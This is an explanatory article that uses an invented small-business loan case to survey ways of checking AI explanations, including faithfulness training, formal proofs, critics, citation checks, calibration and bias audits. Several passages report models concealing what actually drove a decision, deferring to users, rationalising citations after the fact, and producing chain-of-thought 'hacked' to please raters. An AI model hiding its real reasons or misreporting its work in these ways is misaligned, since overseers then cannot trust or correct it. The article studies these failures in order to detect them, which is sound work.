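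FLARE, a related method that Cheah and colleagues describe, gives up part of the guarantee. A language model writes a logic program and then simulates running it, which allows looser reasoning than actually running it would. Comparing the simulation with a real run helps catch steps the model made up.

Even with a real engine, only the calculation is transparent. Suppose the bakery's accounts include an $8,000 bill for flood repairs, and the guideline says that an analyst may add one-off costs back to earnings (both invented). The model could equally well have written this first line:

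```
earnings = 44000 + 8000
```

The ratio would then be 52,000 ÷ 40,000 = 1.3, and the engine would return "approve". Both programs run correctly and comply with the guideline, but neither shows why the model added the bill back or left it out. The reason could be the postal code.

The design does make such an influence easier to find. If the lender runs paired files that differ only in the postal code, it can compare the resulting programs line by line and spot a change even when the recommendation stays the same. The lender should still run each version several times, because a model may write different programs for the same file.

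The lender can also take the choice away from the model by writing one program for all applications, including a fixed rule for one-off costs. The model then only fills in the values and cites the page where it found each one. It may still overlook the flood bill, but the officer can discover that from the accounts. The program does not show how the model reads the file. A proof checker, which verifies that each step of an argument follows from the last, would not show this either.

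### Putting a computed explanation into words

A lender that wants to keep its existing model can compute an explanation with a method such as SHAP and use software to turn the result into sentences. TalkToModel, which lets people ask about a model's predictions in ordinary English, fills in prewritten templates. Such systems use templates to avoid made-up content, according to *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025). Newer systems let a language model write the sentences. One of them, XAgent, simply instructs the language model not to alter the facts.

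The language model here has no part in the decision, so it doesn't have to report on itself. But it can still misreport the scores. Take the bakery's invented scores from earlier: 0.40 for the earnings ratio, 0.35 for the postal code and 0.05 for the late payment. These sentences, also invented, show what can go wrong:

| Sentence | Error | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| "Low earnings and a late payment led to the refusal." | Omits the postal code | Require every factor that scores above 0.10 |
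| "The late payment weighed heavily." | Exaggerates a score of 0.05 | Allow "heavily" only above a set score |
| "Lenders see bakeries as risky." | Adds a reason that nobody computed | Reject any factor without a score |
| "With a better ratio, you would have been approved." | Turns a score into a promise | Reject "would have" unless someone has run the changed file |

To apply these checks to freely worded explanations, the lender can give each sentence to a second language model that hasn't seen the scores. That model lists the factors the sentence mentions, their direction and their order of importance, and a program compares the list with the original scores. Someone should also check a sample by hand, since the second model makes mistakes too.

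Asking readers is a poor way to check whether an explanation is accurate. Feustel and colleagues took 20 exchanges in which people had asked about loan and diabetes predictions, and had one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models answer in place of the original templates. The 20 annotators, who included AI experts and laypeople, found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. But the experts rated the model's answers as less factually correct than the templates, while the laypeople rated them as more correct.

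The annotators barely agreed with one another about correctness, even though they had the underlying data and detailed instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three most consistent experts scored 0.02 and the three most consistent laypeople 0.04. With agreement this low, there is little reason to think the experts saw errors that the laypeople missed. The study is weak evidence about how often the model was wrong, but better evidence that people struggle to judge this by reading.

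If a SHAP score would mislead the baker about what to change, a sentence that accurately describes the score will too.

### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

Sometimes the lender needs the model's own account, and then training is the main option left. Cheah and colleagues turned the influence and mention test into a reward:

1. Insert a word or phrase into a question and record whether the model's answer changes. Some insertions were random words, such as "secretly", and others were opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".
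2. Show the model the altered question with the answer it gave, and have it write 16 explanations.
3. Give an explanation one point if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that did not. Give it nothing otherwise.
4. Adjust the model so that explanations scoring above the average of their group become more likely.

The training data need equal numbers of influential and irrelevant insertions. In the earlier loan example, 40 of 200 changes affected the recommendation, and the model correctly mentioned or omitted the change in 164 cases (82%). A model that never mentioned any change would be right in 160 cases (80%), so training would do little to encourage disclosure. With 100 cases of each type and the same mention rates, the first model would be right in 74% of cases and the second in 50%.

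Cheah and colleagues trained two small open models and measured phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention. Each row in the table shows a separate training run, with the model tested on the same type of insertion used in training.

| Model and insertion | Before training | After, on similar questions | After, on new question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
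| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The rise from 0.04 to 0.664 is large. Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer to new datasets as consistent, but the models trained on random words scored close to zero in the last column.

Transfer between the two types of insertion was also weak. The best result was 0.178, from Llama. Cheah and colleagues write that this model was trained on random words and tested on opinions, and they take the result as a hint that it had learned a general rule about disclosure. In their results table, however, 0.178 is the score for training on opinions and testing on random words. The score for the reverse is only 0.057, so the evidence for a general rule is slight. A lender that trains its model to disclose a branch manager's opinion shouldn't assume that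 it will also disclose a postal code.

A second experiment separated detecting an influence from disclosing it. Cheah and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which makes given example outputs more likely, to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. After training, Qwen's replies correlated with the real influence at 0.55 for random words and 0.59 for opinions. The paper's text and table disagree on the results for Llama. When asked to explain their answers, the same models still left the insertion out, and often wrote that the word did not affect the decision.

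A loan model might therefore answer "yes" when an auditor asks whether the postal code mattered, but still omit it from the letter. The lender can avoid this by asking about each factor separately. But where it can change the factor and run the file again, it should, because with a correlation of 0.59, many of the model's answers will be wrong.

The training also made explanations shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion. This helps the model avoid naming irrelevant factors, but it may remove context the officer needs. Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether the models' answers got worse.

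It is also unclear what the scores measure. The researchers recorded each insertion's influence once, before training, and did not update the records as training went on. If training changed the model's answers, some of the records became wrong. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final tests used the trained model's current decisions or the original model's. If they used the original model's, a score of 0.664 would show how well the trained model explains the original model's decisions rather than its own.

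### Rewarding reasoning that helps an observer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, base the training reward on whether a second language model, the simulator, can predict the first model's answers. The simulator reads a question and the first model's chain of thought and answer, then predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

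In the main setting, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed version leaves it out. If a chain leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites the chain to say that the cue influenced its answer. It tries up to ten times, stopping once the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful chains more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

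The score has to reward admissions of real influence without rewarding false confessions. Hase and Potts use

G-mean = √(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

The earlier loan model, which mentioned 60% of influential factors and 12.5% of the others, would score roughly √(0.60 × 0.875) ≈ 0.72 if the simulator relied only on which factors the model mentioned.

For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions. On one set, the simulator had caught 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer. After training, it caught 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning.

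In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and says she thinks she wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her without mentioning her opinion. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer. The training is meant to make the model disclose when it defers to the user, but the model still defers. Similarly, a loan model that openly cites the postal code still discriminates, but the lender can now act on that disclosure.

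Instructions alone helped much less than training. Hase and Potts tried asking Qwen3-235B for an exhaustive account of its reasoning, giving it a definition of faithfulness, and describing the test to it. The trained model scored 25 points higher than Qwen3-235B did with the best of these prompts. Telling gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer did not reliably help either.

The simulator's accuracy improved much less, by about 2 points, for ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. On two of the four question sets, it improved only because the model's answers became easier to predict, and the reasoning contributed nothing. Training on cues did not help with ordinary changes, and training on ordinary changes did not help with cues.

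Cues that argued against an answer were also difficult. Training raised Qwen's G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that warned against one. Loan files are full of warnings, such as a note saying that approval would be a mistake, so a lender should test this kind of cue separately.

A lender with an open model could probably afford to run the experiment. Hase and Potts estimate that a small version costs about $6.25 in computing and takes two and a half hours. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points, and the lender would have to check whether the same happens with its own loans.

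### Whether a trained model describes itself

A model trained to explain itself can score better without getting better at describing itself. It may learn which phrases usually change answers, which an outsider could learn from the same data. Its behaviour may also change to match its explanations. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a faithful self-description as agreement between behaviour and description, which training can produce by changing either one.

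In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested what a trained model's explanations match. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a cue, and wrote explanations from the results, such as "the response would change to B". Then they trained the model on these explanations. Training changed some of the model's answers, so some of the explanations it had learned from no longer described its behavior.

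Suppose the loan model originally declined the bakery when the file contained the manager's note and approved it otherwise. After training, it declines the bakery with or without the note. A model that had only learned to imitate its training data would still predict that removing the note leads to approval, while one whose explanations follow its current behaviour would predict that removing it changes nothing.

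Guo and colleagues mostly found the latter. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour in 79% of cases for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. They also altered the model's activations, and changes that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89.

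These results depended on a penalty that kept the model's answers close to the original ones during training. Without it, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one, and the correlation fell to 0.53. This suggests that outdated records like Cheah and colleagues' need not spoil the training if the model's behaviour stays close to them, but Cheah and colleagues did not measure how far their models had drifted.

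In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their internal workings. They used established interpretability methods to produce the correct answers to train on. The models learned to predict which text activates an internal feature, how replacing an activation affects the output, and whether removing part of the input would change the answer. The researchers kept the model under study fixed and trained a copy of it, so the copy describes the original model rather than itself.

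A copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained to describe the original model's features scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions. Two closely related models scored 77, while Qwen3-8B, a different model of similar size, scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 after the researchers trained it to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations.

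*Can LLMs Introspect?* interprets this kind of result differently. A model already works in its own internal format, while any other model has to learn to translate it, so the architecture would lead one to expect the model to have an advantage in explaining itself. The jump from 64 to 74 supports this interpretation. On this reading, the advantage is real and useful to anyone who needs to produce explanations with limited resources, but it is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

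Ordinary training can also give a model what looks like self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model could then answer "What will my first word likely be?", although it had never seen that question in training. But it could choose only from the 50 assigned words, and it may just have linked each question to its word. A lender should therefore be cautious about a model that correctly predicts that it will answer "decline", because predicting an answer is easier than saying what caused it.

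### Gains on one measure and losses on another

Cheah and colleagues found little transfer between types of change to the input, as did Hase and Potts. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined transfer between tests of the reasoning itself. They had three small models write several chains of thought for each question, scored the chains on one test, and trained the models towards the best-scoring chains. They then measured the effect on other tests.

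Their measures included the four tests from Lanham and colleagues and the test in which a model unlearns individual steps. When they trained on one of Lanham's tests, another of the four improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training had no effect on the other tests, about 36 of each 72 would improve by chance, so some improvement seems to carry over, but not dependably.

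Two of the tests appear to conflict. When the researchers trained models to be sensitive to inserted mistakes, the results on paraphrased reasoning got worse in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense, because a model rewarded for changing its answer when its reasoning changes may learn to react to every alteration. It will then do badly on the paraphrasing test, which rewards keeping the same answer.

Training on the unlearning test carried over more reliably to the other measures, improving them in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. Sun and colleagues recommend it as the more general target. But the gains were small, averaging 0.013 or 0.020 across all the measures, depending on the training method, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1.

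The study leaves out tests of whether a chain of thought mentions a hint, because their results depend so much on how the tester identifies a mention. It therefore doesn't show whether a model trained to raise phi-CCT would also do better when someone alters its reasoning. Until someone tests this, the lender should train on one measure and judge the result on others. It should also keep some factors out of the training data altogether. If the model learns to disclose the manager's note and the applicant's nationality, the lender can use the postal code to test whether the model also discloses a factor it was never rewarded for disclosing.

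### Why rewarding attractive reasoning can backfire

All these methods compare an explanation with something the model does. Preference optimisation, a common form of training, instead compares it with what readers like. People, or a reward model that stands in for them, score complete responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) examines how this affects chains of thought.

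Suppose the loan model declines the bakery because of the postal code and writes two versions of its reasoning, one that the district looks poor and another that earnings cover payments only 1.1 times. A rater who sees only the text will probably score the second higher, because lenders shouldn't judge people by their district. If this is repeated over thousands of files, the model learns to write about ratios. Nothing in the procedure stops it from using the postal code, and the officer can no longer learn from the explanation that it did.

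*Truthful or Fabricated?* calls this behaviour CoT hacking and proposes to remedy it with causal attribution, which provides evidence of what influenced the answer. A rater who knew that the postal code had changed the recommendation could mark down the version that leaves it out.

Developers can also accidentally reward the wording of a model's reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several such errors in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the most recent, Anthropic reported that it had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such exposure removes a reason to trust the chains, though it does not prove that they became less faithful.

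A lender can't detect such an error from outside, so it should ask its supplier whether any reward depended on the text of the reasoning. It should also avoid training on its own officers' ratings of how convincing the letters are.

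## Establishing trust without relying on explanations

Even after training, a model may leave the postal code out of its reasons. But the loan officer can still check whether the bakery's earnings cover its payments 1.1 times by dividing $44,000 by $40,000 herself. She can also check many other outputs without relying on the model's account of its reasoning. Each check supports only a narrow conclusion, though, and some take years.

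### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof gives the strongest assurance. Its author writes the statement and every step of the argument in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. The check is equally reliable whether a careful mathematician or an erratic model wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, only some of which had such proofs. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one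 could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch reported in *'Give this paper a good review'* that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The commentator thezvi wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs.

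OpenAI did not choose at random which results to formalise, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The errors that people found in the first days are also weak evidence of how many remain. Still, a human referee can miss a sign error that Lean would catch. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about those without a Lean check.

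Checking those results takes experts' time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven of them notable, and only one had formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. The model had formalised every argument in Lean for an earlier set of results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

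A confident tone cannot replace such a check. In First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI later made its own attempt and initially believed that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, then raised that number to six. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

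### What a valid proof leaves open

A formal proof shows that a formal statement is true, but someone must still check that it is the statement people intended. Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes this point about its own set of 68 unsolved problems. It took the Lean versions of 50 problems from a Google project, had an AI write the other 18, and warns that these may contain errors. If a Lean version leaves out a condition, a model can prove it without solving the original problem.

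The same could happen to the lender. Suppose it obtains a formal proof that its program never approves a firm whose earnings are less than 1.25 times its payments. The guideline counts payments on all debts, but the programmer has defined "payments" as those on the new loan. For the bakery, these are $15,000 of the $40,000 (an invented split). The program therefore calculates a ratio of 2.9 and approves the loan, because the proof is valid but concerns the wrong ratio. A credit manager who knows the guideline should therefore read the formal definitions with the programmer. They should also confirm that the proof adds no assumptions and never uses Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets a file run with a proof step missing.

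A valid formal proof of a statement doesn't show that the accompanying written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. When asked for a Lean version of this argument, ChatGPT instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and wrote a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that the Lean proof passed could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

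Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean result needs five, so the paper's result is stronger than what the code proves. They do not say the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

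A self-explanation can have the same flaw, but mathematicians can at least read the Lean code to see which argument passed the check. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because it would have to resolve every ambiguity as the author meant it. But a person can still compare a particular page with its code.

Outsiders also need access to the proof. OpenAI says its model has solved part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Similarly, a lender can't check a supplier's claim to have verified a model if the supplier won't share the tests.

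### Software tests and outside critics

The lender's developers can test an ordinary program without Lean by running it on files with known answers. Earnings of $44,000 and payments of $40,000 should give a ratio of 1.1 and "decline", while earnings of $50,000 with the same payments should give 1.25 and "approve". The developers can also use thousands of random files to test a general property, such as that higher earnings never turn an approval into a refusal.

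Such tests take little effort, but they cover only the inputs that someone tried. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but cannot prove that it has none. If the model writes both the program and the tests, a single misreading of the guideline can affect both, and the program will pass despite the error.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose building the checks into the system. Their design, LLM-Modulo, uses the language model to suggest solutions and leaves the judging to others:

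1. The model reads the problem and proposes a solution.
2. Several critics, which may be programs or human experts, check different requirements.
3. If a critic finds a fault, the model receives the criticism and tries again.
4. The system releases a solution only when it passes every check.

Suppose the lender wants to offer the bakery a loan it can afford. With earnings of $44,000, the guideline allows payments of up to $44,000 ÷ 1.25 = $35,200 a year. In this invented exchange, the model first proposes a longer loan that brings the payments down to $36,000. One critic calculates a ratio of 1.22 and returns the offer. The model then proposes a smaller loan with payments of $35,000, which gives a ratio of 1.26. A second critic confirms that the term is within the lender's limit, and the offer goes to the officer without anyone needing to know why the model proposed a smaller loan.

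This design guarantees that every released offer meets the requirements that the critics check correctly, but the system may still fail to find an acceptable offer. If the model never generates an offer for a smaller loan, the bakery gets no offer, even though a suitable one exists.

Kambhampati and colleagues insist on outside critics because models were poor at criticising their own work. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. Letting it check and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

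Another part of their case is now out of date. They reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out without errors and reached the goal. But *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) found that the strongest language models had caught up with specialised planning programs and surpassed them on challenging benchmarks. The researchers still checked every plan with a separate validation program, VAL. A better model makes the system more likely to find an acceptable solution, and to do so in fewer attempts, but a bank that needs a guarantee still needs the critics.

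The main drawback is that someone has to write the critics, which is not always possible. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) points out that writing reliable critics is not feasible for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. For example, a program can verify a repayment schedule, but it cannot judge whether the baker is a good manager.

### Three questions about a citation

The officer can't prove a factual claim such as "the owner missed one payment in March", but she can look up the source. If the model cites page 4 of the credit report, she can ask whether the page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it.

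Checking whether a cited document exists is the easiest step to automate, because a program can search for it. False references still get through. According to Retraction Watch, Maxim Topaz and colleagues analyzed nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. These rates don't show how often a model invents a source, because authors and editors had a chance to correct the papers before publication. In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. More than 60% of the answers were wrong.

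A reference can also be partly real. In one editorial in an education journal, at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written, and a program that checks only whether the author exists would pass those references.

Whether a source supports a sentence is harder to check because someone has to compare their meanings. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao et al., 2023) introduced a standard way to do this, the ALCE benchmark. It uses a second model to check whether the cited passages together support the whole sentence (citation recall) and whether each citation contributes to that support (citation precision). On one set of questions requiring long answers, even the best systems lacked complete support about half the time.

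Later systems still made many errors. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o with web search on medical questions. The sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Small error rates also add up in a long letter. If each of five statements independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all five are supported is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

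A page can support a sentence even if the model didn't take the sentence from it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) addresses this with a method that works much like LIME but scores each part of the input by how much it affects the model's chance of writing the same sentence. In the bakery's case, removing the credit report might make no difference, while removing the branch manager's note might make the sentence about the late payment much less likely. The model would then have taken the claim from the note but cited the credit report, the more respectable source.

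Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. ContextCite can miss such cases when two documents contain the same fact, because the model can use either. The method also needs dozens of runs per answer, which may be worthwhile for an auditor but seldom is for an officer who has already found the late payment in the credit report.

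Citation checks also cannot detect missing evidence. A letter can cite the late payment and the earnings ratio accurately but leave out the six years of trading.

### Judging predictions by their record

When a model predicts whether a bakery will repay a loan, the lender can only check the model's past predictions against what happened, which may take years. The lender also learns nothing about most of the firms it refused, because they never had a loan to repay. A model that wrongly rejects firms that would have repaid could therefore still have an excellent record. To detect such mistakes, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applications it would normally refuse, and accept some losses.

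An overall record also does not separate easy cases from hard ones. Suppose the lender has 1,000 cases with known outcomes, and the model was right in 900 of them, an accuracy of 90%. The lender sorts the cases by the confidence level the model gave each prediction and finds that the 200 least confident predictions include 60 of the 100 errors. If the model had declined to decide those 200 cases and left them to people, which is called abstention, it would have decided the other 800 with 40 errors, an accuracy of 95%.

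The table continues the example, with invented figures and half an hour of an officer's time per file.

| Cases passed to people | Cases left to the model | Errors left | Model's accuracy | Officers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 0 hours |
| 200 | 800 | 40 | 95% | 100 hours |
| 400 | 600 | 20 | 96.7% | 200 hours |
| 600 | 400 | 10 | 97.5% | 300 hours |

The first 100 hours remove 60 errors from the cases left to the model, and the next 100 remove only 20. Handing off 200 cases at random would remove about 20 errors and leave the model's accuracy at 90%, so the improvement depends entirely on the model being less confident when it is wrong.

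The 95% figure also doesn't cover the 200 cases that people now decide. The model was right in 70% of them. If the officers are also right in 70%, the lender still makes 100 errors in total and has spent 100 hours without reducing them. If they are right in 80%, the total falls to 80 errors. A lender should therefore measure the officers' accuracy on the hard cases before it promises that human review will improve decisions.

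Errors can also concentrate in one group. If 80 of the remaining 800 files come from firms under two years old, and all 40 errors are among them, the model is wrong about half of the young firms.

### Whether a model's confidence means anything

Sorting cases requires only that less confident predictions are wrong more often. If the officer reads "90% confident" and acts on the number, the model also needs to be calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 90% of the cases where it gives that figure. Suppose its average confidence was 97% for the 800 cases and 90% for the other 200. A common measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases:

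0.8 × |0.97 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.90 − 0.70| = 0.056

The lender should look at the gap at each confidence level as well as the average, because a small average can include large gaps. The average here was 5.6 percentage points, but an officer who took the 90% literally would expect 20 errors among the 200 hard cases, and there were 60. By contrast, a model that gave 90% confidence for every file would be perfectly calibrated over these 1,000 cases, but the lender couldn't use its confidence to choose which ones to pass on.

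The lender can get a confidence level by using the probability the model assigned to "decline", asking the model for a percentage, or running the file many times and counting how often the answer is the same. Repeated runs don't need access to probabilities, but they take more computation, and a model can be consistently wrong.

When models state their confidence as a percentage, it is often too high. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues found that the percentages mostly fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as people's tend to. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer to very hard academic questions. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of them correctly, with a calibration error of 89%, and DeepSeek R1 answered 8.5% correctly, with a calibration error of 73%. These results exaggerate the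 usual problem because the researchers deliberately kept questions that leading models got wrong, but they show that a model may state high confidence even when a question is beyond it.

Training seems to be partly responsible. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model's probabilities were well calibrated before the final stages of training and less so afterwards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) blame the usual way of scoring models, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

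They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − 9 × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.9, so the model does best by answering when it is more than 90% sure and abstaining otherwise. The lender can choose t based on how much worse a wrong decision is than a delay.

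A model can make far fewer errors if it declines to answer some questions. OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

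A model that OpenAI entered in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad answered "no answer" to the hardest problem instead of inventing a solution, as Noam Brown of OpenAI recounts in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. This is encouraging, but one problem doesn't show how often the model recognises its limits. Most of the systems in these studies are no longer current, and calibration on exam questions may not carry over to loans. The lender has to measure calibration on its own files, and again after each change of model.

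### Conformal prediction

The lender may want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model being calibrated. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), provides one by letting the system give more than one answer. The lender could use it to predict whether a borrower will repay or default:

1. Collect past loans with known outcomes that the model did not learn from, say 999 of them.
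2. Give each loan a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, take the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new applicant, list every outcome that would score 0.70 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 0.30.

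If the model gives the bakery an 85% chance of defaulting and a 15% chance of repaying, the list contains only "default". If the chances are 60% and 40%, it contains both, and the lender passes the file to an officer. Over many repetitions, the list contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, provided the new loan is the same kind of case as the other 999. Its score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 900. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but more of its lists contain both outcomes.

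The argument assumes the past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information about them. A recession breaks this assumption because loans from good years no longer resemble new ones. The lender's selection of borrowers also breaks it, because the lender knows the outcomes only for loans it approved, and the firms it refused may have been different. If the lender tells applicants which figures to improve, future applicants may also differ from past ones.

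The guarantee is also only an average over all applicants, so the system can be right less often for some of them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 new applicants get a list with both outcomes, which is always right, and the true outcome is missing from the lists of 100 applicants. Those 100 must all be among the other 700, so the system is right in only 86% of the cases where it gives a single answer. Coverage can also vary between groups. If 10% of applicants are young firms, coverage of 72% for them and 92% for everyone else still averages 90%. (These figures are invented.) The lender can calculate a separate threshold for young firms if it has enough past cases from them.

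### Changing a protected trait and nothing else

A high accuracy rate does not show that the lender treats people fairly. Auditors have long tested employers and landlords without having to ask for their reasons, by sending them matched applicants who differ in one trait. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 fictitious job applications. Those with typically white names received about 50% more replies than equivalent ones with typically Black names.

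The same design works on a model, as in the earlier test of how a sentence about religion affected loan approvals, and it costs much less. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen et al., 2024) applied it to applications based on real mortgage data. Applicants described as Black were less likely to be approved than white applicants with identical finances, and would have needed credit scores about 120 points higher to have the same chance. Instructing the model to make decisions without bias largely removed the gap.

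If changing the trait changes the recommendation, and repeated runs rule out chance, then the trait influenced the model, even if every letter cites only the earnings ratio. If the recommendation doesn't change, the auditor can conclude only that the trait, as stated in the file, had no detectable effect. Other entries in the file, called proxies, can carry the same information.

In another invented example, the lender receives 1,000 applications from a northern district and 1,000 from a southern one, and the applicants' finances are similar. In the north, 800 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and in the south 200 do. The model does not use ethnicity, but it approves 50% of northern applicants and 70% of southern ones because of their postal codes. A paired audit that changes only the applicant's ethnicity finds no effect. Yet the model approves 54% of minority applicants (400 + 140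 out of 1,000) and 66% of the others (100 + 560 out of 1,000).

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined an American health-care algorithm that predicted patients' future medical costs in order to decide who needed extra care. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Changing a patient's race would not have affected the score, because race was not an input.

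The auditor should therefore also change likely proxies, such as the postal code, and compare approval rates between groups of applicants with similar finances. A difference in approval rates is harder to interpret than a paired result, since the groups may differ in some relevant way that the auditor didn't measure. And if a postal code does help predict defaults, someone has to decide whether the lender may use it, because an audit can't settle that question.

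### A right answer on the wrong grounds

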